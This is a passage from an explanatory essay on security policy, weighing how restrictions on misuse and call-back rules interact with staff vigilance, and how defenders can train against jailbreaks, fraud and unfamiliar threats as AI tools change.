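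If a call-back rule stops 90% of the requests that staff would have paid, whether or not they are alert, the company loses two payments a year without the restriction and 1.2 with the restriction and relaxed staff. Relaxing still cancels half of the restriction's benefit, but that half is now less than one payment a year. The rule also makes the restriction less necessary, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for resilience.

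These substitutes are most useful against threats that people already understand well enough to imitate or write a rule for. A company can plant known jailbreaks or fake invoices, but not an attack that nobody has thought of. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes a partial solution, in which novice screeners learned to recognise 14 kinds of harmless item instead of weapons and could then find threats by noticing what didn't belong. Security teams could similarly learn what normal traffic on their network looks like.

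Vigilance is harder to keep up when normal behaviour keeps changing, as when companies adopt new AI tools every few months. If a restriction also keeps defenders from seeing what the newest models can do, they may have neither experience of the attack nor a realistic imitation to practise on. In such cases, the argument that rarer misuse does more harm per incident still mostly holds, unless the developer gives some defenders early access or publishes its test results.
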